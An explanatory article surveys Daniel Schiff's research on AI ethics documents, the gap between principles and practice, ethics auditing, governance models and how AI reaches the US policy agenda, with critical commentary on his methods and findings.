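# Daniel Schiff on AI ethics principles, policy agendas and governance

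## Who is Daniel Schiff, and what did he find in AI ethics documents?

Daniel S. Schiff is a political scientist at Purdue University in Indiana who studies how governments, companies and other organisations try to steer artificial intelligence (AI). His research covers the ethical principles that organisations publish, how AI became a policy issue in the United States, and the political effects of deepfakes, which are images, videos or recordings made or altered with AI. He wrote most of this work with others.

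From about 2016, governments, companies and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) began publishing statements on how people should develop and use AI. They ranged from a single page of principles to national strategies of more than a hundred pages. The term "AI ethics document" covers any such code, set of principles, framework or policy strategy.

Schiff's *Curriculum Vitae* lists a 2012 philosophy degree from Princeton, with a thesis on the ethics of AI, and a 2013 master's degree in social policy from the University of Pennsylvania. From 2013 to 2017 he worked at the Philadelphia Education Fund, a non-profit, where he became director of research. He received his doctorate in public policy from Georgia Tech in 2022, with a dissertation on how AI reached the agenda of US policymakers. He joined Purdue that year and later took a year's leave to serve as the first head of responsible AI at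 the bank JPMorgan Chase. Purdue University's profile page, *Daniel Schiff*, adds that he was secretary of the group behind IEEE 7010, an industry standard on AI and human well-being. He is now an associate professor. Purdue University's *Faculty promotions and tenure approved by trustees* (2026) dates the promotion to 17 August 2026, so a CV from that spring still lists him as an assistant professor.

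Daniel Schiff directs the Governance and Responsible AI Lab (GRAIL) with Kaylyn Schiff, a fellow political scientist at Purdue. They founded it in 2022 because most academic think tanks in the field worked on security, international relations or the technical side of AI, and fewer on its wider social and political effects. According to Purdue University's *GRAIL researchers explore social, political implications of AI as legislation expands*, the lab brought together more than 40 faculty members, students and affiliates from six universities. It runs a database of political deepfakes, a hub for surveys of attitudes to AI and, with Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an archive of AI laws called AGORA.

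### Who writes the documents, and why

Schiff began collecting AI ethics documents as a doctoral student, with two philosophers, Justin Biddle and Jason Borenstein, and Kelly Laas, a librarian who specialises in ethics codes. In *What’s Next for AI Ethics, Policy, and Governance?*, Schiff, Biddle and colleagues (2020) gave an early report on 88 of the documents at AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society. Public bodies had written 50, companies 20 and NGOs 18.

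The public bodies were mostly rich countries and the intergovernmental organisations those countries dominate, with China, India and Mexico among the exceptions. Schiff and his co-authors worried that if wealthy service economies set the terms, their focus on AI in health care, education and finance could leave research on agriculture or basic infrastructure short of money. The interests of rich and poorer countries also conflicted more directly. According to India's strategy, automation might move customer-service and technical-support work from India back to richer countries, and Mexico's strategy includes the same concern about factory jobs.

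The corporate documents came from large technology firms such as Microsoft, Google, IBM, Baidu and Tencent. The NGOs were professional associations, think tanks and one-off gatherings, and some had consulted hundreds of people. Few of these NGOs build or regulate AI, so they have to rely on persuasion. They had some success with other organizations that wrote AI ethics documents. The European Commission and the British and Australian governments, for instance, acknowledged NGO texts such as the Asilomar AI Principles, which came out of a 2017 conference.

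Schiff and his co-authors set out six motivations, in three pairs, for organisations to write AI ethics documents. They thought the usual suspicion of "ethics washing", the attempt to look ethical without acting accordingly, was too simple.

The first pair consists of goals, which are social responsibility (a real wish to do good and prevent harm) and competitive advantage (economic or political). The second consists of strategies. An organisation may plan to change itself internally, or it may want to intervene in the world outside, for example by adopting a voluntary code in the hope of preventing a law. The third consists of signals, since an organisation may want others to see it as responsible or as a leader. Mexico's strategy is an open example of the second signal, with its proud description of the country as the first Latin American nation "to join this elite club."

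The typology adds the point that these pairs are independent of one another. For example, a company that publishes principles to delay regulation is engaged in external intervention, but it may be doing so to protect its profits, because it believes hasty rules would do harm, or both. Similarly, a company that wants to look responsible may also be responsible.

The typology can't show which motive was at work in a given case, and Schiff and his co-authors acknowledged that they had no systematic method for inferring motives. They named no organisation as a mere signaller. Two years later, in *Global AI Ethics Documents*, Schiff, Laas and colleagues (2022) returned to the typology and contrasted it with the ethicist Thilo Hagendorff's view that ethical considerations in AI serve mainly for public relations. They argued that a document like the 294-page *Ethically Aligned Design*, from the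 engineering association IEEE, is hard to explain without some concern for the public good. That is a fair point about one document, but finding out how common such concern is would require a systematic method for inferring motives.

The 2020 paper closed with five features that might predict whether a document achieves its purpose:

- engagement with law and governance, beyond a general promise to comply;
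- specificity, such as naming who should do what;
- reach, meaning how many people read, cite or sign it;
- enforceability and monitoring, since an organisation that invites costly outside scrutiny is less likely to be only signalling;
- plans for iteration and follow-up.

These are untested hypotheses. The 2022 chapter replaces reach with public participation in the list, again without a test. A test would be awkward to design because success depends on the motive for writing the document. If a company wrote one to improve its brand, the document could succeed without changing anything inside the company.

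### Scoring 112 documents

The full study followed in 2021. Other researchers had by then searched similar collections for agreement, but Schiff's team looked for differences between sectors. They reasoned that a list of shared principles can hide disagreement about priorities and responsibility, as well as what everybody has left out.

Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors*, started with 224 candidate documents and kept 112, from 25 countries. Each document had to date from January 2016 to July 2019, be available in English or in a good translation, and deal with both AI and ethics. The team excluded academic articles, opinion pieces and speeches, as well as texts that were too broad (data ethics in general) or too narrow (only self-driving cars). Of the 112 documents, 54 came from public bodies, 32 from NGOs and 26 from companies.

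Two people read each document separately and then met to settle their differences, which took more than 40 hours of discussion. Schiff was always the first reader, to keep the scoring consistent. For each of 25 ethics topics, the readers gave the document 0 if the topic was absent, 1 if it was minor (mentioned in passing) and 2 if it was substantive. A topic counted as substantive if it had its own section or principle, or if the authors developed it in at least two ways, such as by defining it and recommending something.

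These scores produce two measures. Ethical breadth is the number of the 25 topics that a document mentions. Ethical depth is the document's average score across all 25 topics, including zeros.

The team also graded how open the writing process had been and how far each document engaged with law. About three-quarters of the public documents came from at least a partly open process, and half from a highly participatory one. The NGO figures were similar. About three-quarters of the company documents came from a closed process, typically involving a single organisation or a small committee. The readers relied on what each document disclosed, so a company that consulted widely but didn't mention it would count as closed. More than half of the public documents discussed a specific law or regulation and how it applied to AI. About one in three NGO documents did so, and about one in five company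 documents went beyond a cursory mention of law.

Breadth and depth showed the same ordering, with companies last.

| | Public | NGO | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 54 | 32 | 26 |
| Average breadth (out of 25) | 16.6 | 15.5 | 12 |
| Average depth (0 to 2) | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0.76 |
| Average length in pages | 39 | 46 | 14 |

Schiff and his co-authors concluded that companies have a narrower ethical focus and less depth, which "may convey more superficial engagement with AI ethics issues." The conclusion about focus is sound, but the one about depth needs a closer look because of how they defined depth.

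### Are company documents really shallower?

Suppose an invented company document treats 7 topics substantively and mentions 5 more in passing. Its breadth is 12. Its points add up to 7 × 2 + 5 × 1 = 19, so its depth is 19/25 = 0.76, which is also the real private-sector average. An invented government document treats 9 topics substantively and mentions 8 more in passing. Its breadth is 17, its points add up to 26, and its depth is 26/25 = 1.04.

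The company's document covers fewer topics than the government's, but it treats those topics about as fully. Its average on these scores is much lower because every topic it leaves out counts as a zero. Averaging only over the topics each document mentions gives the company 19/12 = 1.58 and the government 26/17 = 1.53.

The real data show the same pattern. In a footnote, Schiff and colleagues recalculated depth without the absent topics and got similar averages for all three sectors, between about 1.5 and 1.63. A rough check using the published averages indicates that the whole gap in depth comes from counting the gap in breadth a second time. If companies had covered 16.6 topics, as public bodies did, and treated each as fully as their actual 12, their average depth would have been about 1.05, slightly above the public sector's 1.02.

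Company documents were also shorter, averaging 14 pages, roughly a third of the length of the others, according to a second footnote. A short text has less room to cover more topics or discuss data protection law, so some of the gap in breadth and legal engagement may reflect format. Schiff and his co-authors respond that the choice of a short format is itself informative. This is reasonable up to a point, since the companies decided how long their documents would be.

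But short documents also help the companies' scores, because the readers judged "substantive" relative to a document's size. A single clear sentence in a one-page code could earn a 2, so a 2 in a short corporate statement may represent much less text than a 2 in a national strategy. Company documents might well turn out shallower on a measure of absolute detail. The study didn't measure that, and it would be hard to do fairly because much of the text in many government documents is about matters other than ethics. The scores support the conclusion that company documents are narrower, but it remains unclear whether they are also shallower.

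Documents written with less participation and less discussion of law also covered fewer topics in less depth. Schiff and his coauthors suggest that participation helps to shape ethical priorities, but they call the correlations inconclusive in their notes. Companies write short documents in private, and any of these traits could be causing the others.

### Shared topics and missing ones

The five highest-scoring topics overall were social responsibility, transparency, bias and fairness, privacy, and safety and reliability. This fits the best-known search for consensus, *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019), in which Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena reviewed 84 documents and found convergence on transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence (avoiding harm), responsibility and privacy. Schiff's team searched the Jobin collection for candidates, so the two studies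 share many documents, and Schiff's is only partly independent confirmation of the earlier one.

The sectors differ on topics below the top five. Public bodies gave far more weight to economic growth and unemployment than the others did. NGOs paid more attention than companies to accountability, misuse and misinformation. Companies put social responsibility and trust relatively high, along with problems that might have an engineering fix, such as bias and transparency. Schiff and his co-authors think these differences partly reflect whom each sector believes it answers to. More surprisingly, they concluded that governments were more openly driven by economic competition than companies were, which critics miss if they look only for the profit motive in corporate ethics.

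Artificial general intelligence (AI able to match people across most kinds of task) and existential threats were among the lowest-scoring topics. Authors who raised them mostly argued that the danger was uncertain or unrealistic and not a current priority. Schiff's team noted that this might worry readers concerned with long-term safety. Cultural sensitivity, psychological effects, misinformation and AI's effect on how people relate to each other also scored near the bottom. So did relationships between humans and robots, partly because the team had excluded documents mainly about robots.

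These findings cover documents only up to July 2019, when both the 88-document and the 112-document collections end. ChatGPT was released more than three years later, and the low scores for general intelligence and misinformation are probably the most dated results. *Worldwide AI ethics*, by Nicholas Kluge Corrêa and colleagues (2023), reviewed 200 documents, some of them from after 2019, and identified at least 17 recurring principles, with transparency again at the top. The consensus on the leading principles therefore held up in the larger collection. But the review didn't use Schiff's breadth and depth scores, and its count can't show whether companies have since closed the gap.

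### Education as a test case

Schiff worked in education before he worked on AI policy, and two articles he wrote alone combine the two subjects. *Out of the Laboratory and Into the Classroom* (2020) is an essay on AI in education, mainly intelligent tutoring systems (software that adapts its lessons to each student) and artificial teaching agents with human-like traits. Such tools are meant to convey the material and tailor it as a teacher would, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of the article. Schiff argues that these systems were entering schools while public debate focused on other uses of AI. He sketches two idealised futures to show what the technology might offer and what it might damage, then considers whether peer reviewers should act as gatekeepers against harmful research. He ends with recommendations for more socially responsible work in the field.

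In *Education for AI, not AI for Education*, Schiff (2021) reviewed 24 national AI strategies, about 1,491 pages in total, published between 2016 and early 2020, to see whether governments had noticed AI in education even if the public had not. He sorted his findings into two categories. "Education for AI" means training people because of AI, by producing AI experts, preparing the workforce and teaching the public what AI is. "AI for education" means using AI in schools and universities, either for teaching and learning or for administration. He marked each topic as present, absent or borderline. He was the only coder, so there is no measure of agreement between coders, but the categories were few and easy to tell apart.

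Education was a priority in 21 of the 24 strategies, but nearly always as a way to prepare people for AI. Twenty-two governments wanted to train more AI experts, and at least 21 discussed preparing workers for disruption. Only nine discussed AI for education in any depth, and Schiff put the number at four or five on a stricter reading. Only five (China, India, Kenya, Malta and Spain) covered both teaching and administration. He had also planned to code for the ethics of AI in education, but dropped this because there was too little discussion of it to count.

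Schiff also coded health care, to check whether national strategies treat every sector as a means of building an AI industry. At least 21 of the 24 strategies discussed how AI could be applied to medicine, which makes the treatment of education look like a choice. Schiff argues that governments saw education as a tool for economic competition, and that this view crowded out interest in applying AI to education itself. He grants that policymakers may simply not have heard of the research on AI tutoring, and his data can't show which explanation is right.

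Among the exceptions were the Indian and Kenyan strategies, where the hope was that AI might make up for gaps in the school system, such as poor access or the lack of individual attention. In richer countries like Malta and Singapore, the idea was to relieve teachers of routine work such as marking.

AI in the classroom was mostly off governments' agendas when Schiff did his count, but at least the two largest AI powers have since taken it up. Future of Being Human's *US and China Vie for AI Leadership in K-12 Education* describes China's announced plans to embed AI at all levels of teaching and a 2025 US executive order to advance AI education for young Americans. The motive looks familiar, though, since both governments present early investment in AI and education as critical to future economic leadership.

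## What would turn AI ethics principles into practice?

Some companies that published AI principles also announced concrete measures. The software firm SAP proposed an ethics steering committee and an advisory panel, and IBM gave its employees recommended actions and questions. Others offered only principles. Futurice, a consultancy, promised to "avoid creating or reinforcing bias" but did not clearly explain what it would do differently. Researchers use the term "principles-to-practices gap" for the difference between an organisation's AI principles and what its staff and systems do.

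Schiff, Bogdana Rakova, Aladdin Ayesh, Anat Fanti and Michael Lennon tried to explain the gap between AI ethics principles and practice in two papers. *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (2020) gave five causes and proposed impact assessment as a remedy. *Explaining the Principles to Practices Gap in AI* (2021) regrouped the causes into six and kept the same remedy.

### Six causes of the gap

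The 2021 list starts with incentives. A firm that puts profit and avoiding legal risk first may never build the processes or culture that would let an engineer raise an ethical concern, even if nobody there means to mislead the public. Schiff and his co-authors see a company as a set of coalitions with competing aims. As in his earlier typology of motives, he rejects the idea that principles are merely public relations.

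AI also has wider effects than engineers usually consider. They tend to think about the physical harm one product might cause, while most work on responsible AI deals with bias and transparency in particular models. Many harms come from numerous systems acting together over time. For example, social media algorithms that steer people towards entertaining videos may contribute to political polarisation, which a bias test on one model wouldn't detect.

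The divide between disciplines is another obstacle. An engineer applying a company policy on "fairness" has to choose a mathematical measure of it, and the available measures involve trade-offs. Even a sensible choice can fail in use. For example, an algorithm that advises judges on sentencing may work badly outside the jurisdiction whose data it was trained on, and judges may trust it too much or too little. Social scientists are more alert to such problems, but their accounts of justice can be too vague to build into software, and engineering teams can't carry out some of their remedies, such as changing the structure of capitalism.

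The "many hands" problem is that responsibility for an AI system is divided among many people. Engineers are responsible for product quality and managers for revenue, and both may expect someone else to handle the social effects. The ethicists or compliance staff who get that job often work too far from the system's design to change it.

Knowledge gets lost inside organisations too. Somebody has to notice a possible harm, record it where the right team can find it, and explain it in terms that team understands. Software developers have routine ways to flag a bug, but if they have none for an ethical problem, the team may never discuss it.

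The sixth cause is that there are too many solutions. A 2019 review by Morley and colleagues found 106 tools and methods for responsible AI. Many lack adequate instructions, and developers have little evidence about which ones work or where they work.

Schiff and colleagues drew these causes from existing research and their own reasoning. They didn't measure how much each one contributes, and they don't claim the list is complete. The right remedy depends on which causes matter most. A better method should help if companies mostly lack know-how, but if they mostly lack a reason to act, they can ignore it or apply it half-heartedly.

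Tools have so far not closed the gap between AI ethics principles and practice. Cools (2025), in *Navigating the responsible AI landscape*, drew on 22 expert interviews from 2023 and found such a gap in transparency and explainability at the BBC, Britain's public broadcaster. Ruster and Davis (2025), in *The Gaps that Never Were*, question the metaphor of a gap. Researchers who picture a gap have built many "bridges", such as toolkits, guidelines and frameworks, but the problem persists.

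### Measuring well-being with IEEE 7010

Schiff's own remedy is also a bridge of this kind, although he and his co-authors meant it to organise the existing tools. In the 2020 paper, Schiff and colleagues set six criteria for such a framework. It should be:

- broad, covering many kinds of social and economic effect;
- operationalizable, so that each principle leads to specific actions at a given stage of development, with somebody accountable for them;
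- flexible enough for different systems and organisations;
- iterative, with new assessments as the system or its setting changes;
- guided, with clear instructions and public evidence that it works;
- participatory, with a say for the people whom the system may affect.

They considered impact assessment a promising way to meet these criteria. Their main example was IEEE 7010, a well-being standard that Schiff and his four co-authors had all helped to develop. Schiff had taken up the subject by 2019, when he wrote a workshop paper with Murahwi, Musikanski and Havens, which his CV lists as *A New Paradigm for Autonomous and Intelligent Systems Development: Why Well-being Measurement Matters*.

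Under IEEE 7010, a developer begins with an internal analysis of who will or might use the system and what harm could follow. The standard has twelve domains of well-being, including health, work, education, community, the environment and psychological well-being. The developer then asks users and other affected people about effects on areas such as their relationships, finances or work-life balance. These two steps show which domains matter, and the developer picks a measurable indicator for each. If the worry is air pollution, the developer uses a validated measure to check whether it has risen or fallen. The developer keeps measuring after release, because nobody can observe a system's real effects at the design stage.

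The papers illustrate the process with a hypothetical company whose AI chooses where to plant trees, based on how much carbon the new forest could store. The company's internal analysis might reveal effects on species diversity, the local economy and native groups. The company would then consult conservationists, landowners, scientists, officials, local businesses and native populations. It might start with a single target, such as forest area as a share of all land, and after the consultation add the number of people who need treatment for neglected tropical diseases or the economic losses from natural disasters. It would then feed the new data into the system as extra targets or constraints.

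Suppose the original system picks the planting sites x that store the most carbon, C(x). A simple revised version would pick the sites that maximise C(x) − λD(x), where D(x) is the expected burden of disease and λ is the weight the company gives it. If λ is zero, the system behaves as before. The assessment can show that disease matters to local people, but somebody still has to decide how much stored carbon to give up to prevent one case. The landowners, officials and native groups may well disagree about that.

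It is also hard to tell which changes an AI system caused. Disease or air pollution can rise for unrelated reasons, so a before-and-after comparison doesn't isolate the system's effect. The developer would also need to compare the results with those from a similar place without the system, which would often be difficult to arrange.

Schiff and colleagues called guidance the most challenging of their six criteria, because no manual could match every possible harm to a fix. They recommended separate guidance for particular sectors and types of system. They also wanted companies to put engineers on teams with social scientists and ethicists, and universities to teach impact assessment. In a 2019 review of about 200 courses in AI, machine learning and data science, little more than one in ten mentioned ethics in the syllabus or course description.

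There is little evidence that anyone uses IEEE 7010. The authors knew of no ecosystem-restoration effort that had assessed its AI in this way, and the 2021 article gives no example of a company that had applied the standard to anything else. The authors themselves called for public evidence of effectiveness, which the standard still lacked. Other tools have the same weakness. According to *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (2024), researchers have concentrated on whether such tools are usable and neglected whether they change how people develop AI or what the resulting systems do.

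### What ethics auditors do

A company that assesses itself can choose not to look closely. An audit, in which somebody checks the company against a set of criteria, should make that harder. Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez (2024) investigated what such audits actually involve in *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing*.

They interviewed 34 people from 23 organisations in seven countries. Eighteen organisations audited other firms, and in the other five the interviewees audited their own employer. Nine organisations were in the United States, six were in Spain, and the rest were in Canada, the United Kingdom, Australia, India and Singapore. The interviews took place between April and August 2022, before ChatGPT was released and the European Union enacted its AI Act, a binding law on AI across its member states.

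The audits followed the planning, performing and reporting stages of a financial audit. The auditor and client first agreed on the scope, which could be a single algorithm or the company's whole way of managing AI. Most of the work was identifying risks and testing models, often for disparate impact, where a system's results are worse for one group than for another. One auditor described removing 20 input variables from a client's model and adjusting its settings, which greatly reduced the disparate impact. If fairness and accuracy conflicted, the client decided which to favour.

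Almost every audit produced a technical report, but nearly all the intended readers were inside the company. Auditors seldom consulted the general public or vulnerable groups. Many had no specific measure of whether an audit had succeeded, and some had never thought about the question. They concentrated on bias, privacy and explainability, so their work was much narrower than the impact assessment Schiff and his co-authors had wanted.

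The interviews also give some empirical support for the six causes. Auditors described data scientists who didn't want to hear from other teams, and three teams that worked on the same issues without speaking to one another. At some clients, nobody could find the data or the people who had decided on a model's trade-offs. Incentives came up most often. A majority of interviewees discussed regulation as a reason for companies to commission audits, and reputation came second. One auditor said companies talked about AI ethics but didn't budget for it because there was no well-defined regulation.

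The lack of clear rules also made the audits harder to conduct. Auditors had no standard test even for a common problem like bias, and clients asked them questions that regulators hadn't yet settled. Some clients weren't ready for an audit because they kept no inventory of their models.

Independence is another problem. Financial auditors are supposed to be separate from whatever they examine, but external AI ethics auditors often combined auditing with consulting and hoped the client would keep them on. Many acknowledged that their work might not be "true" auditing. Schiff and colleagues see this as a transitional stage in which auditors turn vague rules into workable methods that stricter audits could build on, and they think it would be premature to call it a failure.

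That may be right, but interviews with auditors are weak evidence for it, since auditors have a stake in their work being seen as valuable. The researchers found people through LinkedIn, company websites and their own contacts, and about a third of the 100 they approached took part. Comparing AI systems before and after an audit would be a better test.

They recommend that companies fund AI governance properly and build the data infrastructure that audits need. They also recommend that auditors consult more widely and work towards external reporting, and that policymakers give more detailed guidance.

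### Does the public notice?

Companies and governments might keep their promises without much regulation if people punished broken promises. Schiff has tested part of this idea for governments. In *Assessing public value failure in government adoption of artificial intelligence*, Schiff, Schiff and Pierson (2022) ran a survey experiment with 1,460 American adults. They randomly assigned respondents different texts so that they could attribute differences in the answers to the texts, which described cases resembling real uses of automated decision systems in child welfare and criminal justice.

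The researchers studied the effect of public value failure, which occurs when a government service falls short of values that the public expects of it. They tested fairness, transparency and human responsiveness. Respondents judged the government substantially more harshly when it used a system that was unfair or lacked transparency, in both policy areas and across political ideologies. The researchers' summary of their results doesn't single out human responsiveness in the same way. In 2025 Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and three co-authors published another survey experiment, which used policing to study how institutional factors affect citizens' views of AI in government.

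The 2022 experiment shows that people object to an unfair system once they know about it. Outside an experiment, people have to find out that a system is unfair before they can object, and they can't learn this from audit reports that stay inside the company.

Schiff's more recent research looks at companies. Since 2024, he has presented work with Kaylyn Schiff, Girard and Wilhelm on whether ethics commitments and audits increase public trust in AI. An announcement for *Does Responsible AI Pay?*, a Quello Center talk at Michigan State University, describes a wider project that combines the auditor interviews with survey experiments on corporate ethics strategies in the United States and Germany. The project also includes a study of how much people used Claude and ChatGPT after their makers, Anthropic and OpenAI, made contrasting decisions in a dispute with the Pentagon over safeguards on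 military AI. The announcement gives no findings.

The usage study has a clear advantage over a survey because it tracks what people do. People may tell a researcher that they would leave a company over its ethics and then stay out of habit. But nobody randomly assigned users to one chatbot or the other, so even a large shift between them would need careful interpretation. New models, price changes and publicity around the dispute could all have affected use, and some users may have cared more about the politics than about whether a company had kept its word.

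### Governance beyond voluntary principles

If customers don't hold companies to their promises, someone else may have to. In *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, Schiff (2026) sets out five choices about how to govern AI. The first is whether to concentrate authority in one body or spread it across countries and sectors. The second is how strictly to monitor and enforce the rules, and the third is whether the rules should be stable or easy to change. Stable rules help companies plan, but they can go out of date. European officials had been working on AI for years when the popularity of generative AI took them largely by surprise in late 2022. The fourth choice is whether companies should lead or share control with the public, and the fifth is whether to target a few measurable problems or AI's wider social effects.

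Schiff then compares four existing systems of governance that combine these choices in different ways.

| | Aviation | Climate change | Organic food | Open-source software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Central, with local enforcement | Mostly national | Mostly national, with some shared labels | Highly decentralised |
| Monitoring and enforcement | Strict and costly | More monitoring than enforcement | Limited and inconsistent | Open code, no formal enforcement |
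| Rules | Mostly stable | Adaptive | Still developing | Adaptive |
| Control | Government, with industry involved | Shared | Mostly industry | Spread among technical contributors |
| Scope | Mainly safety | Emissions, with some wider aims | Health, animals and the environment | Fairly broad |

Most of the chapter is a forecast, and he doesn't recommend any of the four outright. He expects international AI governance to look most like climate policy, with shared goals, wide national discretion and little enforcement. He compares AI auditing to organic food, where private certifiers do much of the checking and a producer can pick a favourable one. One possible result is a strict, aviation-like system for technical problems such as bias and safety, alongside a looser set of campaigns and reforms for everything else. His recommendations are modest. He suggests that researchers and practitioners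 develop adaptable rules and experiment with auditing, public participation and different degrees of centralisation.

Schiff takes the case for industry leadership seriously. Companies do most AI research, employ some of the strongest experts and have inside knowledge of their own systems. They may be able to design efficient safeguards that a government could match only by training many expert auditors. Strict regulation is also expensive and, at worst, slows innovation without protecting anyone.

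Schiff answers, relying partly on other people's criticisms, that expertise doesn't make companies accountable. Voluntary schemes have led to accusations of ethics washing, and auditors who also work as consultants have conflicts of interest. Supporters of shared control argue that it would make AI governance more legitimate and trustworthy. Schiff finds that governments and companies endorse public participation almost everywhere but rarely let it affect decisions, and he expects this to continue. He also takes seriously the worry that many people know too little about AI to contribute. He thinks private certification could work if its designers get the details right and the industry doesn't capture it.

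Many of the interviewed auditors' clients couldn't trace their data or explain how they had chosen their models. This suggests a stronger reply than the chapter's to industry's best argument, that companies understand their own systems. But the clients worked in fields such as finance, insurance, health care and telecommunications as well as technology, and companies that build the most advanced models may keep better records.

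## How does AI reach the agenda of US policymakers?

Before a government can write binding rules for AI, its policymakers have to decide that AI deserves their attention and form a view of the problem. Agenda-setting is the process by which some issues, and some ways of describing them, get that attention. The description matters because a legislator who sees AI mainly as a race with China will probably want different laws from one who sees it mainly as a cause of wrongful arrests.

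Schiff's dissertation, *Setting the Agenda for AI* (2022), examined early US AI policy through federal documents, messages from the public and Congress, and an experiment on state legislators. He later published an article on each of the three.

Schiff started from the Multiple Streams Framework, a theory associated with the political scientist John Kingdon. It divides policymaking into three partly independent streams. In the problem stream, people present some condition as a problem, often by pointing to a "focusing event" such as a disaster or to an indicator such as the unemployment rate. In the policy stream, specialists develop solutions, which tend to survive if they look technically feasible and fit policymakers' values. The political stream includes public opinion, interest groups and the make-up of the government.

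A policy window is a short period when a recognised problem, an available solution and political will coincide, making policy change possible. For example, a wrongful arrest caused by facial recognition might be the focusing event that draws attention to the problem, a pause on police purchases of the technology might be the solution, and a newly elected majority might provide the political will. People who try to bring the three together are called policy entrepreneurs.

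### Ethics in the federal documents

In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, Schiff (2023) applied the framework to 63 documents from 2016 to 2020 that the federal government had listed on AI.gov as key to its AI strategy. The documents included strategies, budget papers, technical reports and statements of principle. He coded more than 4,100 paragraphs for the problems, solutions and events they mentioned, and gave each document equal weight in the main comparisons so that the longest ones wouldn't dominate.

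Schiff asked which of two approaches to technology policy the documents fitted better. The "traditional" approach aims at economic growth and national strength and relies on experts. The "transformative" approach puts social goals first and gives the public a larger role.

Schiff looked for three issue frames, which are ways of describing an issue that emphasise some aspects over others. The innovation frame appeared in 59 documents, the ethics frame in 57 and the geopolitical frame in 37. But innovation was the most frequent frame in 40 documents and ethics in only 12. Ethical language was common in introductions and mission statements but less so in the detailed sections. Officials also tended to treat ethics as a means to other goals. The Department of Commerce, for instance, worried that suspicions of bias might slow the adoption of AI.

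The most common "problem" was the risk of missing out on AI's benefits. Officials usually proposed direct solutions to economic problems, such as training more people to fill a shortage of skilled workers or opening up more data if developers lacked it. Four solutions made up 53% of all those Schiff coded: cooperation (mostly between government and industry), research and adoption, access to data, and workforce training.

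Ethical problems were less likely to come with a solution of their own. Forty-one documents mentioned fairness or bias, 28 inequality or inclusion, and 25 human or civil rights, often as items in a long list. So few documents proposed a stronger safety net or redistributive taxes that Schiff dropped those solutions from his analysis. Only ten documents mentioned a scandal, disaster or protest, and 40 mentioned a traditional event such as a technical advance or a geopolitical development.

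The size of the imbalance depends partly on how Schiff sorted the problems. The four most common, all traditional, made up 44% of mentions, and five transformative problems made up about 16%. The remaining 40% includes privacy, safety, transparency, trust and accountability, which he classed as "hybrid" because officials often discussed them as a way to widen adoption of AI. A reader who counts privacy as an ethical problem regardless of why officials raised it would find more attention to ethics in the same documents.

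Schiff offers three preliminary explanations for why ethics seldom became policy. Some proposals, such as reducing structural inequality, may have gone beyond what US policymakers would accept. Other concerns had no obvious technical fix. Agencies also interpreted broad ethical goals through their usual work, so the road safety agency could deal with the safety of self-driving cars but not with inequality. Schiff recommends that people who care about AI ethics turn their concerns into workable proposals for particular agencies.

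Experts also had a much larger role than the public. Twenty-four documents proposed some form of public engagement, but officials were far more specific about which experts to involve and in what role.

Schiff was again the only coder, and he studied the executive branch almost exclusively. Later evidence from Congress is consistent with his findings, though. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, found that participants in a Senate subcommittee's AI hearings from 2023 and 2024 overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. When a Senate working group published its AI roadmap in 2024, civil rights advocates accused it of putting industry ahead of the public, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Senate AI report meets mostly disappointment, condemnation*. Chuck Schumer, the senator behind the roadmap, had put innovation and competitiveness first on the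 group's agenda.

### Does Congress follow the public?

The public might still influence policymakers by talking about AI, even without a formal role. In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) tested this using about 4.9 million tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles that mentioned artificial intelligence, all from January 2017 to December 2019.

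Schiff measured frames with lists of keywords. A message with at least one word from the ethics list counted as using the ethics frame, and it could also count as using the innovation or competition frame. The method is transparent, but longer texts are more likely to contain a keyword. This partly explains why about 90% of the newspaper articles counted as using the innovation frame, against 19% of the public's tweets. It is safer to compare trends within one group. The share of Congress's AI tweets that used the ethics frame grew from almost none to about half over the three years.

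Schiff then compared weekly totals. When the public's AI tweets rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much the weekly number usually varies), Congress sent about 1.5 more AI tweets that week, a 22% increase over its average of 6.7. A similar rise in tweets from Congress was accompanied by only 2.4% more from the public.

Same-week figures can't show who moved first, so Schiff used a second model that included the newspaper and estimated how earlier weeks affected later ones. The public again appeared to lead Congress, and Congress didn't appear to lead the public. Public attention accounted for 9–10% of the variation in Congress's attention to AI.

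Schiff had expected the public to matter most on ethics, where many people argue that it has a special stake. Instead, he found a statistically significant link for the innovation frame and none for ethics or competition. He concluded that the public influences Congress only when people discuss AI's economic side.

That conclusion is too strong. The estimated increase was 20% for innovation (0.46 extra tweets a week) and 13% for ethics (0.26 extra tweets). The difference of 0.20 tweets could easily be chance, since its standard error is about 0.26 in a rough calculation from the published p-values that treats the two estimates as independent. The data give no sign that the public has more influence on ethics than on innovation, but they don't show that it has less.

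People who tweet with #AI are also unlikely to represent "the public". Schiff acknowledges that they probably differ from other groups who care about AI, and he warns against a strictly causal reading because outside events may have influenced both these users and policymakers. An earlier study of 100 policy topics by Barberá and colleagues found that the general public didn't lead Congress but that more attentive groups had a modest influence. CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025) reports a similar result for state legislators, who responded more to politically engaged partisans. People who post about AI may be another attentive group.

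### The experiment on state legislators

An experiment can separate cause from coincidence more clearly. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes a field experiment, a randomised test on people in their ordinary setting, in which all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States received emails. Schiff and Schiff first published the experiment in a journal in 2023 as *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*.

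Daniel and Kaylyn Schiff ran the experiment in late 2021 with a non-partisan think tank that works on AI. They randomly assigned each legislator one of six emails, with an invitation to a webinar on AI that December. Some versions told a story, such as the growing competition between the United States and China or the police's wrongful arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition. Others offered neutral expert information with fact sheets. Both kinds had one version on economic and geopolitical issues and another on social and ethical issues. A control group received only basic background on the think tank and a link to its website.

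The researchers recorded whether each legislator clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it. Stories raised engagement by 30% over the control email, and expert information did about as well. This surprised them, since governments have put so much effort into acquiring technical expertise on AI. Whether the email was about economic competition or social harm made no difference to engagement in either party.

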